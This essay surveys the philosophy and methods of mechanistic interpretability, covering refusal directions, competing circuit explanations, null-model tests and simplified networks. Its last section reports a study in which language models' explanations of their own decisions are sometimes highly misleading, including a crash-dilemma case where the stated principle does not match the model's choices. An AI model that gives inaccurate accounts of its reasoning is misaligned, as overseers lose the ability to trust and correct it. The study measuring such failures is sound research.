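Dennett offers a test that requires no manipulation. By his test, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is six printed frames of 900 dots each. A program repeatedly laid down ten black dots and then ten white, which produced five black bars, and then added random noise, more to some frames than to others. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending "ten black, ten white, repeat, except for dots 57, 88 …" takes far fewer, as long as the list of exceptions is short. In the noisiest frame, the list is so long that the description saves nothing.

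To apply the test to r, suppose we want to send a colleague a model's decisions on a million requests, half of which it refused. The colleague can already read the model's activations. Sending the decisions one by one takes a million bits. If activity along r predicts 95 per cent of them, we can instead send r and the corrections. Sending r takes about 66,000 bits if it consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, and the corrections take at least 0.29 bits per request, or about 286,000 bits. The total is about 352,000 bits, roughly a third of the original, so the pattern is real. With only a thousand requests, r alone would take 66 times as many bits as the decisions, and this description would not reveal a pattern.

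Whether an explanation describes a real pattern depends on which data one tries to compress. The clock-face account of the modular-addition network (add the numbers and subtract any full turn) compresses its outputs perfectly, so it describes a real pattern in them. It doesn't help compress the activations, which requires the Fourier account. Dennett accepts this sort of mismatch. He made a second set of frames by a nearly opposite process, starting with blurred clouds of dots and sharpening their edges, and the result looks much like the original bars. He argues that even someone who knows which process made a frame can rationally ignore the difference and use the simplest description. That is good advice for predicting the dots, but not for finding out how the network adds.

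Dennett also accepts that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. He imagines Jones, who bets on data using a simple rule that is often wrong, and Brown, who uses a complicated rule that is wrong less often. Both get rich if they allow for their own error rates. They may disagree about a crucial case, and Dennett thinks there need not be a deeper fact that makes one of them right. He doesn't count every supposed pattern as real, though, and remarks that people have made money by selling astrological patterns to others but never by betting on them.

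### A realist account of mechanistic interpretability

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi defend realism in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define the field as the search for explanations that are falsifiable, concern the network itself rather than the software around it, trace causes step by step without gaps, and are "ontic", meaning that they refer to real entities. One of their examples, "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen", traces causes but is not ontic, because there is no aether. Another, "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms", is ontic but doesn't trace a process.

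Taken strictly, this definition has the odd consequence that two researchers could run identical experiments on r and write identical reports, and only the one who believed r was real would be doing mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi remark that people who reject realism may be able to produce only "epistemic" explanations, which help with prediction but need not refer to anything real. They add that the label "mechanistic interpretability" is not a mark of quality.

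They define faithfulness relative to an "ur-explanation", the ideal account of how a network produces its behaviour on a given range of inputs, in terms of the structures it learned in training. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation, and one way to measure the match is to compare the two layer by layer. So faithfulness is well defined only if someone has specified the range of inputs, the network has learned some structure to describe, its activations represent something, and the ur-explanation is unique. A network that memorised random data would have little structure to describe.

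For that last condition they adopt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. To show that activations represent a property, researchers must show that a probe can read the property from them, that removing the information makes the network worse at its task, and that inserting the information where it doesn't belong makes the network treat an input as having a property it lacks. The three results imagined for r come close to passing these tests. But the tests concern properties of the input, and refusal is something the model does. If r passes, a realist of this kind should conclude that r represents the harmfulness of a request, and that the original claim was badly worded.

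Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is an ur-explanation to find by adapting the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were far from true. Neural networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that this too would be a miracle unless the networks' internal representations corresponded at least roughly to things in the world. They then apply the argument to the researcher's explanation. If the explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass the tests for representation, it would be very surprising if the explanation did not approximate the ur-explanation.

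The first application proves less than the two philosophers need. A network might track the world through thousands of overlapping rules of thumb. Its success would then be no miracle, but the network would have no compact algorithm to extract. The philosophers acknowledge that some behaviour may come from memorised answers or faulty heuristics. They also conclude that the ur-explanation is unique, but an argument from success seems to show only that there is at least one, and even their companion paper begins with two teams who gave inconsistent accounts of the same model.

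Their second application is stronger, because an explanation that has to match every layer has many chances to fail. They give the account of modular addition as an example that succeeds. They concede that other explanations match less well, and that replacing part of a network with one of them noticeably changes the network's performance.

In the companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give usefulness a role within realism. They look for properties that reliably indicate truth. One is fruitfulness, which they define as the probability an explanation assigns to data that nobody had when it was devised. They count success on a practical task as a kind of fruitfulness, so if r helped developers with a problem nobody had in mind when r was found, this would be some evidence that r is real.

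Another such property is being hard to vary. They score an explanation by the logarithm of the probability it gives the known data, minus a measure of its complexity, and call it hard to vary if no small edit improves the score. Handling a failure of r by adding "except for requests about chemistry" makes the explanation more accurate but also more complex. If the score goes up, the original was not hard to vary. If every new failure needs another exception, r was probably the wrong variable.

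### Explanations as idealised models

One can reject this picture without thinking that explanations are mere tools. Physicists reason about frictionless planes and treat the Earth and Moon as two points, knowing that both descriptions are false. Dennett adds the economist's perfectly rational buyer and the gene "for" a trait. Such idealisations give up some accuracy so that people can calculate with them, and they can also improve understanding by leaving out details that don't matter to the question.

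*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes explanations of networks as simpler models that researchers build to answer chosen questions about a system, and rejects the idea that a network has a single correct explanation. It also cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting parts, so a complete and correct account might not help anyone understand the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi partly agree. They accept that a maximally precise explanation would capture a good deal of noise, and that the right precision depends on whether someone wants to steer a model or guarantee its behaviour. But they hold that simplified explanations all simplify one fixed explanation, the ur-explanation, and can be checked against it for distortions.

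The strongest objection to the idealised view is that a falsehood helps only if people know where it is wrong. An engineer can safely use Newton's formula for momentum because relativity shows how large its error is at any speed. At a tenth of the speed of light the formula is wrong by about half a per cent, and at nine-tenths it gives less than half the true value. Nobody has a theory that does the same for r. If r predicts 95 per cent of refusals, its users know how often it fails but not on which requests. Rudin made much the same complaint about surrogate models.

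Dennett would say that Jones manages well without knowing where his errors will fall, because he allows for them in his odds. This works for someone who makes many small bets on data with a steady error rate, but it works badly for a single large bet, or when people deliberately look for the exceptions, as jailbreak writers do.

The objection is too strong if it requires people to know every error in an idealisation. People used Newton's mechanics successfully for two centuries before Einstein. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit and couldn't explain why, but they had a long record of where the theory had worked. An idealisation can be safe within the range where people have tested it, provided they know when they are leaving that range.

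### Can researchers check what physicists cannot?

Interpretability researchers are in a better position than the astronomers, who could not rerun Mercury's orbit with one force removed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers can observe a network exactly, repeat an experiment perfectly and set any value at any point, and compare them to a physicist who knows every particle and force and can move each atom at will.

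The access makes it possible to measure directly how far an idealisation departs from the truth. For any question about the network, including "what would it output if we removed r?", researchers can run the network to get the true answer and compare it with the answer the explanation implies. *Dead Salmons* defines the error of an explanation e as

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

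where D measures how different the two answers are and the researcher chooses the mix of questions. If L stays high for even the best explanation of some type, that type is wrong for the job. If no single direction gives a low error for refusal, for instance, then refusal does not depend on a single direction. Researchers can also calculate the error separately for requests in French, or requests about chemistry, and so begin to draw the map that Newton's users lacked.

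Researchers can't check an explanation on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens, so any check covers a tiny sample, and a model may behave differently on the rest. Interventions can also mislead. *Dead Salmons* cites work in which researchers overwrote part of a network's activations and got a convincing result only because the change switched on a different pathway.

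Another difficulty would remain even if researchers could check every input. Dennett illustrates it with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to one rule. A cell with exactly two live neighbours stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on at the next step, and every other cell is off. Anyone who applies the rule can predict the grid perfectly. The grid can also contain "gliders", five-cell shapes that move diagonally, and people have worked out how to use such parts to build a computer that could play chess, which would take up about ten trillion cells. An observer who saw every cell but never thought of chess would find the display meaningless, while one who did think of it could predict the next move with very little effort, though the prediction would fail if stray debris broke the machine first.

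Full access to a network lets researchers test an idea about what it is doing, but they have to come up with the idea themselves. The word "refusal", for example, comes from the person who sorted the prompts into harmful and harmless. Even sparse autoencoders, which need no sorted prompts, start from a hypothesis about what features are like.

### What difference the choice makes

A realist and an instrumentalist could run all these experiments on r and agree on every result, but they would respond differently if r failed on some requests. The realist would suspect that r was not the variable the network uses and look for a better one, which could mean wasting months on exceptions that never matter. The instrumentalist would record where r fails and keep using it elsewhere, and so might never find out that the exceptions share a cause.

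The two views also need different evidence. According to *Dead Salmons*, anyone who claims to have found a network's true algorithm needs evidence that distinguishes it from rival explanations. An instrumentalist can accept several rival explanations as long as each one works. But instrumentalists need controls too, since an explanation can score well on a practical task by luck or for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

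The two views differ most over inputs that nobody has tested. A realist, who believes r is how the network registers danger, has a reason to expect it to work on requests in a new language. An instrumentalist has only r's past successes, and must assume that the new requests are like the old ones. Yet van Fraassen's position suggests that this expectation doesn't require realism. Someone who accepts the claim about r as empirically adequate, and counts the results of interventions as observations, makes the same predictions as the realist and takes the same risk of being wrong.

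In practice, a team's beliefs about what is real matter less than which observations it requires an explanation to get right. A team that checks only outputs can keep the clock-face account of modular addition, but one that also checks activations and the effects of changing them has to give that account up, even if nobody on the team believes that Fourier components are real.

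## What if several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well?

Requiring an explanation to match more observations rules out more candidates, but several may remain. If two conflicting explanations of a network pass every test a team uses, the team has no grounds for calling either one *the* faithful explanation.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the evidence can single out its value. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to ten can't work out what the numbers are, and checking the sum again won't help. Similarly, we can ask whether the usual tests of neural network explanations would single out one explanation, even with unlimited data.

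### Two units that do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a very small example. A network takes a bit x, and two internal units, A and B, each copy it. The output is A OR B, so it always equals x.

To score the circuit {A}, one ablates the rest of the network by setting B to 0. The output becomes A OR 0, which still equals x, so {A} gets a perfect score. So does {B}, by the same reasoning, and so does {A, B}, which leaves nothing to ablate. Researchers often break ties by preferring the smallest circuit, but here that would rule out {A, B}, the only circuit that describes the whole network, and leave {A} and {B} tied. Swapping the two units changes nothing about the network, so no rule that treats them alike can choose between them.

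We can distinguish the explanations by intervening on A. If A alone computed the output, setting A to 0 while B still runs would make the output 0. But B still copies x, so this prediction is wrong whenever x = 1. Setting A to 1 refutes the rival account in the same way.

| What the experimenter does | Network's output | "A alone" implies | "B alone" implies | "A or B" implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
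| Nothing | x | x | x | x |
| Sets A to 0 | x | 0 | x | x |
| Sets A to 1 | 1 | 1 | x | 1 |

The explanations tied because the first test checked too little, and two more questions broke the tie. But in this case we knew where to intervene. In a large model, a backup component may take over only on certain inputs, and researchers may not know it exists.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

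In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every circuit and check how many fit equally well. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two input bits is 1. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 computed XOR without error. There are only 49 ways to choose at least one neuron from each hidden layer, so some of these circuits must use the same neurons and differ only in their connections.

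They then asked what each neuron in a working circuit computes, allowing only simple logical operations as answers. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.4 when only the second is 1, 0.6 when only the first is 1, and 2.0 when both are 1. If we count activity above 1 as "on", the neuron computes AND. With a threshold of 0.2 it computes OR, and with a threshold of 0.5 it copies the first input. These choices multiply across neurons. The average working circuit had about 536 consistent readings, so this one network had more than 45,000 in total.

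Méloux and colleagues also started with an algorithm and searched the network for it. XOR can be computed as "at least one input but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These have different intermediate steps, so researchers should be able to find out which one a network uses. The usual test is an interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on one input, overwrite the neurons that supposedly hold the result of a step with their values from another input, and make the matching change in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

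Swaps of this kind distinguished the accounts of A and B, but they did not single out one explanation of the XOR network. The team tried two algorithms, and both reached 100 per cent, in a total of 159 different placements.

These counts depend on a broad definition of "incompatible". Méloux and colleagues count two explanations of the same behaviour as incompatible if they propose different algorithms, or if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But 85 people could each claim that a different circuit is enough to compute XOR, and all of them would be right. They would disagree only if each claimed that their circuit was how the network computes it.

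As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings that fit equally well rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the team had to skip the largest circuits. No network had exactly one reading, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one perfect placement of an algorithm. When the team trained a network on several logical operations at once, the number of explanations fell, with no clear further drop after four. Spare capacity seems to be part of the cause, since a network that computes more operations has less room for duplicates.

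It's hard to say what this implies for language models, which have far more neurons but also perform far more tasks. Nobody can list all their circuits. As a partial check, the team trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

### If the mapping is free enough, almost any algorithm fits

Méloux and colleagues looked for algorithms in groups of neurons. Researchers studying language models usually assume that a variable is spread over many neurons, so they first recode the activations with a function called an alignment map. They then swap part of the recoded activations, decode them, and run the rest of the network. Most allow only linear maps, such as rotations, although the underlying theory does not require this.

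Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs the task. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order. It also assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every possible output can result from some setting of each layer's activations.

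Roughly, the proof works because each layer's activations identify the input exactly. An unrestricted map can therefore look up the input from the activations, compute any variable the algorithm needs, and store it in its own slot. After a swap, the map only has to decode to some activations that produce the required answer, and the last assumption guarantees that these exist. The researcher then attributes the algorithm to the network, although the map is computing it.

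The team also found such maps in practice, using language models from the Pythia family and the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent even on models with random weights, which cannot do the task. This result goes beyond the proof, which assumes that the network can do the task.

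They then followed a model with 410 million parameters through training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps, but their most complex map scored close to 100 per cent at every stage. The linear maps' scores roughly tracked the model's real ability during training, and came close to 100 per cent only once it was fully trained.

This looks like a good reason to insist on linear maps. Sutter and colleagues find the restriction appealing but say they cannot justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may add something the network lacks. There is also evidence that some networks store some concepts non-linearly, which a linear map could miss.

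Another of their experiments suggests a check that does not depend on the form of the map, which is to test it on new kinds of input. The map's accuracy collapsed when the test sentences used names absent from its training data. A map that captured how the model keeps track of people should work for new people too. New sentences with familiar names did not expose the problem, so the test inputs have to differ from the training data in a relevant way.

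### When two peer-reviewed papers disagreed

Researchers can also reach conflicting explanations without listing every possibility or using exotic maps. In one case, two teams studied the same type of small network on the same task. The network receives two reorderings of five items and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as applying one after the other. Five items have 120 possible reorderings, which gives 14,400 possible input pairs.

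Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and chooses the answer whose matrix best matches the product. As evidence, they extracted the matrices from the neurons and found that two patterns predicted by the theory accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the outputs. Ablating the parts that are essential under the theory destroyed the network's performance, while ablating the parts that are noise under the theory did no harm and often helped.

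Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that the neurons sort reorderings into groups that share a feature, such as having item 5 in first place. Each neuron helps establish whether the answer belongs to one of these groups, and enough such facts identify the answer. This team also tested its account with causal experiments. It reported "completely different conclusions" from Chughtai's team, and needed a great deal of work to find out why.

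Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices reorder a small set of vectors. In the simplest case there are five vectors, and each reordering of the items reorders the vectors in the same way. One can describe this as multiplying matrices, or as grouping reorderings by where they send a particular vector.

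Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test, a program that uses an explanation to guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network. Trying all 14,400 questions would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, but a program based on how the network works should be able to take shortcuts. The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a bad explanation can only weaken the guarantee. With their own explanation, the program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, three times faster than trying every question. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations. For the other 55 per cent of networks, their explanation may be incomplete too.

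Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, use this case to argue for shared auditing standards. They describe the two earlier accounts as partly correct but impossible to compare because the experiments used different methods. Both accounts were incomplete descriptions of one mechanism, though they had looked like tied rivals, and neither peer review nor ablation had shown otherwise. Researchers may not know whether two conflicting accounts are truly tied until someone finds a better test.

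### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

*Dead Salmons* covers all these cases with the error L(e), which it calls the explanation's risk. This is the average gap between the explanation's answers and the network's over a mix of questions. The researcher chooses both the mix of questions and which explanations to admit. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest risk, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

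If the only question about A and B is what the network normally outputs, then "A alone", "B alone" and "A or B" all have a risk of 0, so the task is not identifiable. Suppose instead that the three rows of the table have equal weight and that x is 1 half the time. "A alone" is wrong on half the inputs in the second row and right everywhere else, so its risk is (0 + ½ + 0) / 3 = 1/6. "B alone" also has a risk of 1/6, because of the third row. Only "A or B" has a risk of 0, so the task is now identifiable.

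Asking more questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations. Allowing fewer explanations also shrinks it, but adds an assumption. A researcher who allows only linear maps has assumed that the network stores the variable linearly, and can't also report this as a discovery. *Dead Salmons* therefore recommends that researchers state their assumptions. If several explanations remain tied, researchers should report all of them, for example by saying that either unit is enough, and not just the one their method returned.

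Even when a task is identifiable, different explanations can appear to fit equally well in practice. If x were 1 only once in a million inputs, the risk of "A alone" would be one in three million, and an experimenter who sampled a few thousand inputs would almost certainly see no difference.

### Comparing a trained network with a random one

The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

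In interpretability, the equivalent of the salmon is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Sutter and colleagues found a perfect explanation of one. Other researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on randomly initialised language models and got features that looked interpretable. Such a network can serve as a null model, a control on which a sound method should find nothing. The researcher applies the whole method to B random networks and computes

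p = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that random networks rarely match the score. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One experiment trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the average activations in each layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer. But probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. This is probably because random layers scramble the information about which words a review contains without destroying it. A probe can still detect "awful", and that word alone is strong evidence that a review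 is negative.

A probe can read the sentiment of a review from the trained model's activations, but its accuracy does not show that BERT learned to represent sentiment there. The null result does not rule this out either, and the trained model's advantage did grow in the later layers. The test did give a positive result when probes estimated the latitude and longitude of places from their names. There, probes on the final layers of a Pythia model clearly outperformed those on the random versions.

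Comparison with a null model does not help us choose between incompatible explanations that fit equally well. In the network with A and B, "A alone" and "B alone" would both do better than an account of a random network, yet they contradict each other. The comparison only shows that an explanation depends on something the network learned.

### The realist and the pragmatic replies

A realist can accept these results and still believe that each network has one true explanation. In the A and B network, "A or B" was true all along, but the first test was too weak to show it. The conflict over reordering five items ended when researchers found the common structure. *Dead Salmons* makes identifiability a precondition for realism rather than rejecting realism.

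The neuron with activities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 is a harder case for the realist. Researchers can know everything about that neuron, so no undiscovered fact about it could settle whether it computes AND or OR. The realist's best answer is to look at how later neurons use it. If they respond only when its activity passes 1, it works as AND. If they use the whole range, it isn't computing a logical operation, and neither explanation is true. This seems right to me in principle, but it has a drawback.

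The realist may have to give up the terms in which the original question was asked, and may end up with a description almost as detailed as the network itself.

Some ties between explanations may also be harmless. Méloux and colleagues compare them to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. This lets them ask whether two networks work the same way without describing how either one works.

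They tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. Their score compares the networks' activations on a scale from 0 to 1. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Networks with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the networks that look for duplicates.

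On the Mary and John sentences, Pythia models resembled each other and GPT-2 models resembled each other, but the average similarity across the two families was only 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. However, Sun and Toneva generated variants of these models by altering components outside the known circuit, so any doubt about whether that circuit is the right one also applies to their method.

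The pragmatic reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it gives good predictions and control. Méloux and colleagues point to the dispute over results that arise because overwriting activations switches on a different pathway. Defenders of the method answered that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the network.

That reply holds only for uses that the tests covered. Someone who wants to predict the output of the A and B network can believe "A alone" and never make a mistake, because the two units never differ when the network runs normally. But someone who wants to switch the output off will set A to 0 and find that nothing changes. The "A alone" explanation did perfectly on the ablation test, but the test didn't include setting A to 0.

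### Claims that do not need a unique explanation

The claim that A is enough to produce the output on these inputs is true even though B is also enough. Measured effects are also safe to report, since "setting A to 0 leaves the output unchanged" describes the result of a fully specified experiment. But it would be a mistake to infer from that result that A is unused, and just as risky to infer that a component with a large effect is where the behaviour happens.

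An explanation that has been shown to be wrong also stays wrong when several others fit equally well. The clock-face account of modular addition gets the network's internal steps wrong, however many other accounts fit them. And if all the tied explanations lead to the same prediction about a new input, the tie does not matter for that input. Researchers can rarely list every tied explanation, but they can compare the ones they have, and a disagreement between them suggests that the prediction is unreliable.

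Showing that only A produces the output requires much more evidence than showing that A produces it, because a researcher has to rule out every other route through the network, including any that stay inactive until A fails.

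## Can an unfaithful explanation still predict what the model will do?

A person who wrongly believes that unit A alone produces the A-or-B network's output will make no wrong predictions until someone sets A to 0. Explanations of larger models can fail in the same way, and people may not notice because they rarely test the prediction that would expose the mistake.

### A lender that looks only at postcodes

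Imagine a lending model that decides only by postcode, approving everyone from some postcodes and rejecting everyone from the others. Most people in the approved postcodes have high incomes and most in the rejected ones have low incomes, so postcode matches income band for 95 per cent of applicants. An analyst who has studied past decisions reports that the model decides by income.

Suppose the model approves 500 of 1,000 applicants. Of those it approves, 25 have low incomes, and of those it rejects, 25 have high incomes. The analyst's explanation correctly predicts the other 950 decisions, and its accuracy will stay about the same as long as new applicants resemble the old ones.

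Suppose better-paid people move into the rejected postcodes until income matches postcode for only 70 per cent of applicants. The model has not changed, but the explanation now predicts 70 per cent of its decisions. The explanation's accuracy on any group is the share of that group whose income matches their postcode, so it depends on where people live.

Rejected applicants usually want to know what they would have to change. Of the 500, 475 have both a low income and a rejected postcode, so a model that used either one would turn them down. The analyst tells each of them that a higher income would change the result. The model ignores income, so this is wrong all 475 times. A pay rise might let someone move to an approved postcode, but then the new postcode would get them the loan. The analyst has made a prediction under intervention, a prediction of what happens when someone changes one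 thing and holds the rest fixed. Here the change is to an entry on a form instead of an activation, but the same reasoning applies.

The explanation therefore correctly predicts the model's decisions for 95 per cent of familiar applicants and 70 per cent of applicants from a changed population, but it never correctly predicts the effect of a pay rise. Its accuracy on familiar applicants is not enough to work out the other two results.

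### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Real networks show the same gap between familiar and new inputs. Researchers often study a network by simplifying its activations, for example by keeping only the few directions in which they vary most. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network simplified in this way still behaves like the original.

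They trained a two-layer network on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. After "( [ ] {", the next closing bracket must be "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. The network's first layer seems to compute how deeply nested each position is, and an attention head in the second layer uses that depth to attend to the matching opening bracket. They compressed the vectors that determine where this head attends from 32 dimensions to as few as four, using 1,000 training strings to choose the dimensions.

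On short strings with familiar bracket patterns, the compressed network made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original stayed nearly perfect, but the compressed network often made different predictions. This is probably because compression preserved whether the nesting depth was odd or even but lost some detail about the exact depth. A closing bracket's depth always has the same parity as its partner's, so parity is often enough on short strings. On harder strings, the compressed attention head tended to attend an even number of places too far back.

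Another simplification, which forced the head to attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on every test except strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the original got about 75 per cent right and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone who studied the simplified version would have overestimated the original.

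Friedman and colleagues then trained larger networks to predict the next character of Java programs, and compressed one attention head at a time. The compressed network's predictions matched the original's less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for a head that seems to help copy names from earlier in a program. With that head compressed, the predictions matched on 75 per cent of characters in repeated words in Java, and on as few as 61 per cent in the other languages.

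The team found no gap on Java programs with deeper nesting than the training data, perhaps because code written by people contains other clues to which bracket comes next. The team also found none when a network that follows written commands was given a familiar verb in new combinations. So a simplification can still predict a network's behavior on new inputs if that behavior doesn't depend on what was left out. These networks were small, and the team simplified only one component at a time. They suspect that simplifying a whole circuit would cause larger divergences.

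### Forecasting from a clue that is not a cause

Later work looked for the reverse case, in which an account that fails a causal test still predicts behaviour on new inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to label bracket strings as valid or invalid. Two rules fitted all the training strings, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring the brackets to nest properly. The team kept all strings that satisfy only the first rule, such as ")(", for the test.

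Every network reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on ordinary strings, but on the test strings some applied the nesting rule, others counted brackets, and a few only checked whether the first bracket was an opening one. Those few can't have been relying on that shortcut for ordinary strings, because it mislabels half of the invalid ones.

The researchers then examined the attention heads, using only ordinary strings. In some networks, a head distinguished the positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones, which is the sign of bad nesting. Networks with such a head were more likely to apply the nesting rule to the test strings. To see whether these heads caused the behaviour, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly. Networks with one type of nesting head then followed the rule less well, as one would expect if the head caused the behaviour. Networks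 with another type followed it better, so the presence of that type of head had correctly predicted use of the rule even though the head interfered with it.

Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They want to predict what a network will do, even if the pattern they predict from plays no part in producing the behaviour. But their result does not quite show that a false explanation predicts well. In many networks, the head did not carry out the nesting rule. It was still a sign that the network followed the rule, and the forecast relied on that claim, which was true.

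Anyone who relies on symptoms needs to know how reliable they are. The team could check this because it had 270 networks and could look up how each behaved on the test strings, but nobody has 270 versions of a leading commercial model to check against. The team also cites an experiment by Huang and others in which features that cause a model's behaviour predicted its errors on new kinds of input better than features that don't cause it.

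Causal tests on familiar inputs were also a poor guide. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, and its effect on those strings correlated only weakly (0.24) with its effect on the test strings. An intervention can mislead just as an observation can if researchers try it only on the inputs they already have.

### Do models' explanations of themselves help others predict them?

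A language model can also explain its own decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these self-explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. For instance, the model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model, the predictor, sees that question and answer and then a description of a similar patient. It guesses what the first model will say about the new patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

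The team tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, ranging from very small open models to leading commercial ones of late 2025. The questions came from seven datasets. Three were medical, and the others covered income, employees leaving their jobs, the results of a bank's marketing, and moral dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes. Except in the dilemmas, each pair of cases was two records from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. The team used 1,000 pairs from each dataset and averaged the results of five predictors.

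The score, normalized simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5 per cent of the time without explanations and 82.05 per cent with them. The score is 0.0955 / 0.275, or about 0.35, so the explanations removed roughly a third of the errors. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations made the predictors worse.

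All 18 models scored above zero, from 0.11 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.37 for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model that narrowly beat every commercial one. Scores varied widely by subject. The average across models was 0.43 on diabetes and 0.06 on the crash dilemmas, where every Gemma model scored below zero. Some of the shortfall arises because models do not always give the same answer to the same question. But when the team measured this for two models, it found that a predictor that knew each model's most likely answers would have scored 0.78 and 0.91, compared with actual scores of about 0.35.

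The team calls an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in 5.8 per cent of cases for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the men. These figures may overstate how often explanations do harm, because they don't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation.

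These failures did not look like attempts to hide prejudice. On the income questions, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people differed in race, sex or age, but on the breast cancer questions they were 1.83 times as common when only one of the two patients had received radiation therapy. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the facts that matter most to the task.

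### Where the gain comes from

An explanation might help a predictor without revealing anything about the model that wrote it. To test this, the team replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer, then compared the scores for the top three models in each family.

| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
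|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 0.342 | 0.312 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.332 |
| GPT-5 | 0.359 | 0.317 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.302 | 0.280 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.329 | 0.302 |

A model's own explanations did better than another model's in every family, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to their own workings that outsiders lack. But the advantage is small, since explanations from another model, which had no access to the decision it was explaining, produced 88 to 95 per cent of the gain. Most of the gain is therefore not evidence that a model can report on itself. That doesn't make it spurious, since two models may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, and an account of one would then be roughly true of the other.

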